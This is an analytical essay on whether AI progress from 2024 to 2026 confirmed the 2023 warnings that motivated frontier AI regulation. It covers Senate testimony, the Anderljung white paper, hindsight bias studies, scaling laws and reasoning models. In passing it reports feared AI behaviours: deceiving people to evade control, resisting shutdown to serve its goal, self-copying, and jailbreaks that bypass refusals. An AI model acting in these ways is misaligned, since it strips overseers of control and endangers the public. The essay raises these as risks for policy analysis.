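# Did AI progress from 2024 to 2026 bear out the 2023 case for urgent frontier AI regulation?

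## What was warned of in 2023 and which rules were asked for

Frontier AI regulation means legal duties aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, rather than at particular uses of AI such as hiring or policing. The idea reached legislators in 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By that summer, researchers, company heads and US senators were discussing licences for AI developers like those that banks and drug makers need.

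Advocates of urgent regulation warned in 2023 that AI models might become dangerous enough to threaten public safety within two or three years. They argued that work on rules had to start at once because rules take a long time to write. Sceptics answered this urgency claim by saying that such rules would burden harmless systems. Some advocates gave dates, and the earliest of these had passed by December 2026, so we can check a good part of the claim against events. How much we can check differs a lot from one speaker to the next.

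### Foundation models, training compute and the frontier

The systems at issue were mostly large language models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, such a model learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023), explained this in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* by comparing it to auto-complete on a phone, on a much larger scale. People then give feedback on the model's answers, which the developer uses to make the model more useful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

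A foundation model learns from broad data and can then be used for many different tasks, such as summarising a contract, writing computer code and answering questions about chemistry. A program that only composes music is not a foundation model, however well it does so.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It interests regulators partly because, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins. Legislators can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The paper's example was 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had yet used on one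 model. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months. Lawmakers later wrote thresholds of this kind into law.

The same white paper defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Many of the duties it proposed, such as risk assessments, apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so the definition had to include models that only might be. A model can therefore meet the definition and turn out harmless without anyone having made a mistake. Some of its authors preferred to leave danger out of the definition and cover any model that exceeds existing capabilities.

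### The white paper of July 2023

Anderljung and colleagues were 24 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and they did not all endorse every claim. They gave four examples of what a dangerous model might do:

- let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon;
- produce and spread persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, with very little instruction from the user;
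- supply hacking abilities that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evade human control by deceiving people.

The paper was more guarded in its footnotes. It said the first signs of the weapons risk had already appeared, citing a drug-discovery system that other researchers had used to find toxic molecules, but that system was narrow and fell outside the paper's own definition of frontier AI. It acknowledged that AI might help defenders against hacking more than it helped attackers. It also said it was unclear whether models would become deceptive, but that it would be rash to rule this out.

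The 2023 case for regulating the model itself, and not just its uses, began with the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. Overall performance improves smoothly as models grow, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly (other researchers disputed this). Users also find new abilities after release. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and giving it a calculator or search engine improved them further. A test on the day of release can therefore miss what people will be able to do with the same model a year later.

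There was also no known way to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably, and users kept finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. Even a perfect understanding of a model's abilities would not have solved this, because the same skill can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and the developer often cannot tell which one is asking.

Their last reason was proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. After Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted copies on public websites within about a week. Google DeepMind had a model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced, while an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took two years.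 Their rule of thumb was that others match or beat a new result after one to two years. Together, these problems mean that a developer could release a dangerous ability without knowing it, fail to contain it, and be unable to recall the copies. They therefore wanted duties to begin during development.

The white paper also conceded that the models then in use did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities, as it defined them. It advised regulators to assume that the next generation could have them, because nobody could predict when such capabilities would arise and current models were already impressive. It gave no year or probability. Because this was advice about what to assume under uncertainty, a harmless next generation would not by itself show that it was bad advice.

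Anderljung and colleagues then argued that the work was urgent because an effective regime is slow to set up and AI progress is fast. Put explicitly, if a dangerous capability will arrive in T years and a working regime takes R years to build, work must begin within T − R years, and if R is as large as T it must begin immediately. They estimated neither period. They listed the arrival date among their main uncertainties, and they warned that premature or badly aimed rules could entrench a poor understanding of the technology and hold back safety research as well as other AI work. Still, a legislator who thought T might be three years, and who knew how long major laws usually take, had reason to start even while doubting that the danger would come.

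### Dates given to the Senate

Estimates of T came later the same month. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists three witnesses for the hearing of 25 July 2023: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI into three periods. Short-term risks, such as bias, invasion of privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to appear. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. Long-term risks, which he did not date, would come from systems that act with growing autonomy and become hard to control, and at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole.

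His confidence about the middle period came from growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He treated the power of a system as roughly the product of the three. Multiplying his low figures (2 × 1.4 × 2) gives nearly 6-fold growth a year, and multiplying his high figures (5 × 2 × 2) gives 20-fold. Over two to three years, that compounds to between about 32-fold and 8,000-fold. The range is so wide that the "straightforward extrapolation" he offered the senators cannot have been a strict calculation, and none of these rates converts into a level of skill at biology.

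For that step he relied on a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity specialists. Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on expertise that people can't find through Google or in textbooks. According to the study, the models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He described the results only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest. That was defensible given the subject, but it meant outsiders could not check the findings behind his projection.

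Counted from the hearing, the forecast's window runs from July 2025 to July 2026. Its condition about guardrails is less clear. Guardrails could mean training a model to refuse, in which case the model still has the knowledge and a laboratory test with the safeguards switched off should reveal it. They could also mean controls on who can use a model and how. The forecast would then be about what a would-be attacker can actually obtain, which depends on what companies and governments went on to do.

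Amodei was less precise when he spoke at the hearing. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the whole hearing, and his opening statement there omits the guardrails condition. He later called the biological risks "likely" to come in two to three years, and near the end he told senators to target 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". At that point he restated the condition more bluntly, saying that without something in place to restrain what people could do with AI, "we're gonna have a really bad time". He thought truly autonomous systems were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not much further. He also said that AutoGPT, a 2023 program that set chatbots to work on tasks across the internet, was not yet very effective and worried him only as a sign of where things were going.

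Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave longer and wider time ranges. He had once expected AI to take between a few decades and a century to match people at most cognitive tasks. He now thought a few years to a couple of decades plausible, and saw a "significant probability" that superhuman AI was a few years away. He warned that loss of control, in which a system resists being switched off because staying on serves its goal, could emerge "in as little as a few years". His range for human-level AI, from about 2026 to the early 2040s, reflects the uncertainty, but nothing that happened by the end of 2026 could refute it.

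Bengio did, however, give a rough figure for R. He wrote that scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need significantly more than five years to deal with the threats. Together with Amodei's estimate of two to three years for biology, this implies that governments were already behind in July 2023. Bengio also told the senators that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred. He gave no starting probability, so the figure cannot be turned into a forecast.

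### The open letters of March and May

Two earlier texts had drawn far more public attention, but neither contains a forecast that can be judged right or wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. It had over 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, and eventually more than 31,000. The signers asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, but did not say when this might happen or how likely it was. The closest they came to giving a date was saying that it was already time for independent review before training and for limits on the growth of compute.

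The second text was a single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) of 30 May, it called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, but Meta's leaders did not. It gave no date or probability and proposed no particular rule, which may be one reason so many people could sign it. It is evidence of little beyond how seriously leading figures took the risk in 2023.

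### What they wanted governments to do

The least demanding proposals were meant to let regulators know what companies were building. Bengio wanted developers to register any advanced AI trained with more than a set amount of compute, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers.

Amodei asked that new models undergo safety tests during development and again before release, with priority given to misuse in biology, hacking and radiological materials. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House some testing of this kind a few days earlier. Amodei wanted Congress to make it compulsory and to set standards that a model had to meet before anyone could deploy it, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and that, without better measurement,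 the system would be a rubber stamp. He suggested that NIST, the US government's standards institute, oversee the work.

Altman was the best-known advocate of licensing. His written testimony for the hearing of 16 May proposed licensing or registration for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". At the hearing, he said he would create a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale and can take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony two years later as "worlds away" from this appearance. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, which works like the approval of a medicine, from a licence to develop one. The case for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies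 use models internally long before the public does.

The strongest powers requested were to block a model or withdraw it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, asked for a review before wide deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration gives medicines, and for a monitoring agency with authority to recall products. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* includes both men's proposals. In July Russell proposed a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and removal from the market for systems that break the rules. Bengio wanted to use criminal law against the development of systems with dangerous capabilities. He also suggested strict requirements or bans on highly advanced AI built with methods known to risk producing systems with goals of their own. His example was reinforcement learning, or training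 by reward, which developers have since made central to their best models. He urged governments to stop releases of large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

These people differed on how soon they wanted the strictest rules. Anderljung and colleagues said governments could encourage standards and consider more reporting "today", but they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate. They thought it was urgent to start the work, but that licensing the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden. Bengio wanted licences and audits under way within months, and the signers of the March letter wanted training stopped at once. If a licensing law in 2023 would have come too early, that counts against the more impatient proposals but hardly against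 Anderljung and colleagues' white paper.

### Could, might and will

The warnings varied in strength. "Could" means that the danger is possible and serious enough to plan for. "Substantial risk" is a stronger claim, but how much stronger is unclear, since one listener may hear a 10% chance and another 50%. None of these texts put a percentage on the danger. The claims they made without hedging were about other things, mainly that AI was improving fast and that regulation is slow.

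The distinction was already getting blurred at the hearing. In the transcript that Hendrix published, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years away. Bengio said he agreed about the timeline, but added in the same answer that it could also take a couple of decades. The table therefore states each claim as strongly as its author did.

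| Who | What | By when | On what condition | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | New foundation models have capabilities that threaten public safety (weapons, disinformation, hacking, evading control) | The next generation; no year | None stated | "Could"; prudent to assume |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Other developers match or beat a new model's results | Within one to two years of its release | None stated | Commonly happens |
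| Anderljung and colleagues | Building a regulatory regime is slow while AI progress is rapid | From July 2023; no durations | None stated | Flat assertion |
| Amodei | Chips, chip speed and algorithms keep improving at a compounding rate | No slowdown "anytime soon" | None stated | Slowdown not likely |
| Amodei | AI can fill in all the missing steps towards a large-scale biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026; in speech, some chance of 2024 | No appropriate guardrails | "Substantial risk"; in speech, "likely" |
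| Amodei | People misuse AI on a grand scale in hacking, chemistry or nuclear technology | The same two to three years | None stated | "Could" |
| Amodei | Autonomous systems become hard to control | After the biological risks; no year | Greater autonomy; at the extreme, no appropriate safeguards | "May" |
| Bengio | AI matches people at most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | None stated | Plausible |
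| Bengio | People lose control of an AI system | As little as a few years | The system's goal includes or implies its own survival | "Could" |
| Future of Life Institute | AI poses profound risks to society, including loss of control | No date | Inadequate planning and management | "Can" |
| Center for AI Safety | AI poses a risk of extinction | No date | None stated | A risk worth global priority |

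## How to judge a warning after the event

Someone who asks whether the warnings of 2023 were right may mean any of four things:

- Did the capability arrive by the forecast date?
- Did harm follow?
- Was the advice sound, given what people could know in 2023?
- Would the proposed rules have helped?

A warning can be right about which capabilities will arrive but wrong about the harm they will cause, or correct on both and still propose a useless remedy. Tests on the models can settle whether a capability arrived, but harm also requires somebody to use it and the defences to fail. Whether the advice was sound depends only on the evidence available in 2023, not on what happened later.

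### The Duluth drawbridge

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) uses an invented case that separates the four. The city of Duluth builds a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. Its disaster commission warns that ice or debris could catch under the bridge, dam the river and cause a flood. It recommends that the city consider paying an operator to watch the bridge all winter and raise it in time. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so hiring one is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. The city decides against it. In the first winter, a barge breaks loose and lodges under the bridge among blocks of ice, and the river floods a bakery.

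The danger arrived, harm followed, and an operator would have prevented it, but it is much less clear that the advice was sound. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past sixty years, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in ten years. A retired inspector remembered four or five in forty years but could not say when. On that record, a careful official could have put the chance below 10% and decided not to spend the money.

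If the barge had stayed at its mooring, the danger would not have arrived, but the commission's advice would have been no better or worse. If ice had piled up under the bridge while the river was low, the danger would have arrived but caused no harm. If the barge had jammed the lifting machinery, the commission would have been right about the flood but wrong about the operator. Likewise, an AI model could become able to guide someone through making a weapon in the year a witness predicted, but nobody might use it that way, and the law in force might not cover the model.

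### What people do once they know the ending

Kamin and Rachlinski presented this case to 76 Stanford undergraduates. Of the 25 who heard it as a planning hearing before the winter, 24% would have hired the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after the flood. The judge told them to go by the chance of a flood as it stood when the city decided, yet 57% held that the city should have hired the operator. For about half of this group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. This made little difference (56% with the warning, 58% without). People at a trial tend to look for someone to blame, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

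Two errors can produce such a result. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what people could have known when they made it, and it can occur even when someone judges the probabilities correctly.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read 150 words about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Other groups read that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate, and they too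 gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the students who were told nothing. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome received a higher probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When he asked 80 more students to answer as if they did not know the result, the difference fell only to 9.2 points.

The outcome that students read about also affected which facts they thought had mattered. One sentence in the text said that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who read that the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Later events can change how people read the evidence from 2023 in the same way. AutoGPT's clumsy attempts at online tasks can seem an obvious early sign of progress or a dead end, depending on what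 came later.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of this experiment and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the "as if you did not know" version with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran the same version with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Their effect was 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure may be an earlier report of the same study.

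The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias has a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 on the same scale. So knowing what happened probably distorts people's view of 2023, but it can't explain every change of mind about it.

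Hindsight bias is also hard to correct for. Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. In a related study that Fischhoff describes, people made predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. These findings are a good reason to work from what people wrote in 2023, including each "could" and "likely", rather than from anyone's memory.

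The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would end the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in both versions. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

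Another of their experiments is relevant to governments that chose not to regulate. Forty students judged a man who took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 on average if he later learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. People would probably also judge a senator who opposed licensing in 2023 by how they think licensing would have turned out.

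Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. Most thought the outcome should count. The 44 who said it should not also rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded, by 0.64 standard deviations.

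### When the outcome is fair evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. The students in these experiments knew everything the physician or the gambler knew. Baron and Hershey point out that in ordinary life we often don't, and then the outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. If all you know about a space-shuttle launch is that it ended in disaster, it's reasonable to guess at first that the decision to launch was a bad one. Courts face this problem constantly, and according to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, they handle it haphazardly.

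The outcome is more useful for judging some of the 2023 texts than others. Outsiders could not check the study behind Amodei's forecast about biology, so what models could do by 2026 is fair evidence about the forecast. Anderljung and colleagues published their reasoning, so readers can assess it directly and rely less on the outcome.

Outcomes can also help people make the next decision of the same kind, just as a card drawn from an unfamiliar deck gives some information about the rest. The record of 2023 to 2026 should therefore affect how much weight people give to the next forecast from the same source, even where it can't show that the earlier advice was bad.

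### When it pays to act early

To judge whether the advice was sound, we need a test that doesn't depend on what happened afterward. The law has had one since *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), which decided who should pay for a barge that sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand held that an owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if the burden of taking it, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss, L, or B < PL. The 10% in the Duluth case comes from this formula. Weather forecasters use the same arithmetic. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss that bad weather would cause, so the user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

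A law on frontier AI needs two adjustments. It will avert only some share r of the loss. And if the danger arrives late enough, a government can wait, learn more and still legislate in time, so the case for an *early* rule depends on p, the chance that the danger arrives before a later law could be ready. Let C be the cost of the early rule. The expected loss without the rule is pL. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L. The early rule is the better choice when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

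p × r × L > C

Besides what companies spend on compliance, C should include delays to useful products and to safety research, and the damage if legislators write a poor law early and cannot easily replace it.

An early law also takes time. If Bengio was right that the work would take well over five years, and the danger was three years away, r would have depended on whatever interim measures a government could introduce sooner.

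As an example with invented numbers, suppose the danger has a 10% chance of arriving in time (p), the early rule would prevent 20% of the damage (r), and the damage would total $1 trillion (L). The rule's expected benefit, p × r × L, is then $20 billion, so it is worth adopting at any cost below that. In nine cases out of ten, the danger does not arrive in time and the rule prevents nothing. In the tenth, the rule prevents $200 billion of damage and the other $800 billion still occurs. Anyone judging by results would call the rule a waste in nine cases and quite possibly a failure in the tenth. Yet adopting it was the right decision in all ten if it cost $10 billion, and would have been the wrong one at $25 billion even if the danger had arrived in time.

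The formula uses averages, which suits a city deciding every winter night whether to salt its roads. A legislature decides about frontier AI only once or a few times, so good and bad luck have little chance to even out. It might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the worst case, as people do when they insure a house. Because the average alone does not show how bad losses can get, Stephenson, writing in 2025 about forecasts of extreme hazards, derived the variance of the total loss as well as its expected size.

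A government can also adopt something short of a full regime. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extended the weather model to users who can wait for a newer forecast before deciding. Waiting is attractive when better evidence will come soon and could change the decision. Some cheap rules also produce that evidence. Suppose that licensing costs $20 billion and averts a fifth of a $1 trillion loss, while a duty to report on new models costs $0.5 billion and averts a twentieth. Licensing is then worth its cost only if p is above 10%, but reporting is worth its cost if p is above 1%. On these made-up figures, someone who thought in 2023 that p was about 3% should have supported reporting and opposed licences.

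### How people can abuse the formula

With a large enough L, the formula can justify almost anything. If p is only one in a million and r is still 0.2, the justified cost is $20 billion when L is $100,000 trillion. That is roughly 900 years of world output, and anyone who puts a money value on human extinction can reach a figure like it. No evidence can distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred million, yet using the smaller chance would cut the justified cost to $200 million. Opponents of regulation can make the same kind of argument by supposing a one-in-a-million chance that the law delays a cure for a terrible pandemic. The formula is only useful when p rests on evidence that someone could dispute, and when the conclusion would still hold if p were a few times smaller.

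People often assume a value for r. Bengio's hundredfold cut in the chance of a rogue AI amounts to setting r at 0.99. In the example above, that would raise the justified cost from $20 billion to $99 billion with no change in the danger. A more careful estimate would break r into steps. If the law has an 80% chance of covering the dangerous model, the required tests then have a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and the resulting safeguards have a 50% chance of stopping the misuse, r is 0.2. If the model's developer is beyond the law's reach, r is zero. Much of the 2023 testimony was evidence about the danger, and even good evidence of that kind does not raise r.

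### Claims that something "could" happen

Fischhoff noticed that probabilities for one-time events are hard to check. If someone claims that the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, 7% or 98.6%, nobody can prove them wrong. Since no such war happened, only an estimate of 100% can be ruled out. "The next generation of models could be dangerous" is even harder to refute, because it is compatible with any result.

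Evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. Suppose a witness spoke of a "substantial risk" that a capability would arrive by a certain date, and a reader thinks it equally likely that the witness meant 50% or 5%. If the capability arrives in time, the odds become ten to one in favour of 50%. If it doesn't, they become only 1.9 to one in favour of 5%, because the chance of a miss was 95% on that reading and 50% on the other. One missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that the risk was small. Four misses would shift the odds to about 13 to one if the forecasts were independent, but the forecasts of 2023 mostly relied on the same growth in chips and algorithms, so the shift would be smaller. If the witness could only have meant 5% or 1%, a missed deadline would barely change the odds.

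Failure to find a capability counts against a warning only if the testers turned the safeguards off and knew how to get the best out of the model. Progress on the steps towards a capability is often more informative than whether it arrived by the deadline. Amodei's forecast implied that models would gradually fill in more of the missing steps towards a biological weapon. If the models of 2024 had been no better at those steps than the models of 2023, that would have counted against his forecast well before July 2025. It should also count against a speaker if they say every year that the danger is two to three years away. The absence of an attack is weaker evidence than any of these, partly because a warning can lead people to prevent what it warned of.

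A vague claim should earn less credit than a specific one, even when events seem to bear it out. The Center for AI Safety's statement gave no date, so no capability that arrived by 2026 can confirm it as a forecast. Amodei named years and could have been wrong, so he deserves more credit if the capability came on time. Sceptics should be judged the same way. Those who said in 2023 that dangerous capabilities were decades away took a real risk of being wrong, unlike those who said only that the danger was speculative.

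## Whether progress slowed: the scaling doubts of late 2024 and the reasoning models

Amodei's warning about biology depended on the more general forecast that AI would keep improving at the same pace. He told the senators to set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. In late 2024, many people thought progress had stalled. If they had been right, legislators would have had more time and his warning would have lost its main support.

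### The growth rates in the testimony

For a given training time, training compute depends on the number of chips and their speed, whose growth rates are two of the three that Amodei multiplied. His figures for these two imply that training compute grows between 2.8-fold (2 × 1.4) and 10-fold (5 × 2) a year. The research group Epoch AI has since measured this growth directly. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, which is well within Amodei's range.

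He expected chip speed to double every one to two years. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar, a slightly different measure, has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The gains came in bursts, with almost none until the middle of 2024.

Algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same capability with less compute, is harder to check. A title listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls it the least understood driver of AI progress. If we accept Amodei's doubling and multiply it by Epoch AI's fivefold growth, we get tenfold growth a year, or 1,000-fold between July 2023 and July 2026. That fits Amodei's own figures, but they allowed anything from about 200-fold to 8,000-fold over three years, a range wide enough to make the test easy to pass.

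Growth in one input, the supply of AI chips, did slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, the share of the supply that each of these runs uses doubles every year. That can't continue forever, although Epoch AI expects the main trends to last until 2030.

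### Why each gain costs more than the last

More compute does not produce a proportional gain in ability. During pretraining, developers track a model's prediction error, or loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 means the model typically gave the right word a probability of about 5%.

Amodei was one of the researchers who documented how smoothly models improve, when he worked at OpenAI. The relation between loss and compute, known as a scaling law, is roughly a power law:

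L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α is small. If we take it to be 0.05 for illustration and ignore E, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

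So diminishing returns were part of scaling laws from the start. Models improved steadily because developers kept multiplying the compute, and at fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. A disappointing new model might mean that the scaling law no longer held, that the developer had not increased compute enough, or that it had run short of text to train on.

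Falling loss is also a poor guide to skills. Most words in a text are easy to predict, so the average loss depends little on the few that require knowing some chemistry. Many tasks also need a long series of correct steps. If a task has 50 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it will finish 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61% of the time. Smooth improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look like years of failure followed by a breakthrough.

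### The reports of a wall

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had finished a first round of training on a very large model, code-named Orion, and that the result had fallen short of what the company wanted. Bloomberg cited two people familiar with the matter, according to TechCentral's reprint of the story, *Trouble ahead?* (2024). In the version carried by NDTV, Bloomberg also reported that Google's next Gemini model was not meeting internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed its Claude 3.5 Opus model. The companies were struggling to find new high-quality text written by people, and two sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on.

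The Information, a technology news site, had reported something similar. According to Futurism's summary, some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was no better than its predecessor in certain areas, such as coding. Much of the later coverage retold these stories, so the many headlines came from a fairly small number of anonymous insiders. Chang and Ke's December article for DIGITIMES, for example, drew on The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters.

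Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the same case under his own name. At the NeurIPS conference on 13 December, he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He expected AI systems that reason, which he thought would be harder to predict, and he did not say that AI would stop improving.

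Company heads denied there was a problem. Altman posted that there was no wall, and Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* observed that executives remained optimistic, at least in public. Their denials were weak evidence because they were asking investors for billions of dollars.

People who wanted to delay regulation could point to a slowdown, because if dangerous capabilities were further away than people had feared in 2023, legislators could wait and learn more. But that follows only if pretraining was the only way to make models more capable and the models already in use were safe. Some people who believed in the slowdown still wanted strict rules. Gary Marcus, for example, had argued since April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns, and he had asked the Senate in 2023 for reviews before release.

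### How reasoning models work

OpenAI had already shown another way to make progress two months before Bloomberg's story, when it released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering.

The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model attempts each problem several times and writes out its working, called a chain of thought. The program marks the answers, and the developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the kind of working that led to correct answers.

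OpenAI did not publish its exact method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its R1-Zero model. According to a lecture from Stanford (2026), R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question during training. Suppose four of them are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The algorithm divides each difference by the spread of the rewards, then uses the result to make the model more or less likely to produce the text of that attempt. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so developers need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

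Nobody has to write out example solutions. Habits such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. R1-Zero's accuracy and the length of its answers rose together during training. The method also eases the shortage of data that worried Sutskever, because the model produces its own training material. But the method works best where a machine can grade the result.

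Developers can also use more computation on each answer after training. An older technique is to generate many solutions and take the most common one. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the benefit levelled off before 100 solutions per problem. A reasoning model can also use extra computation to think for longer.

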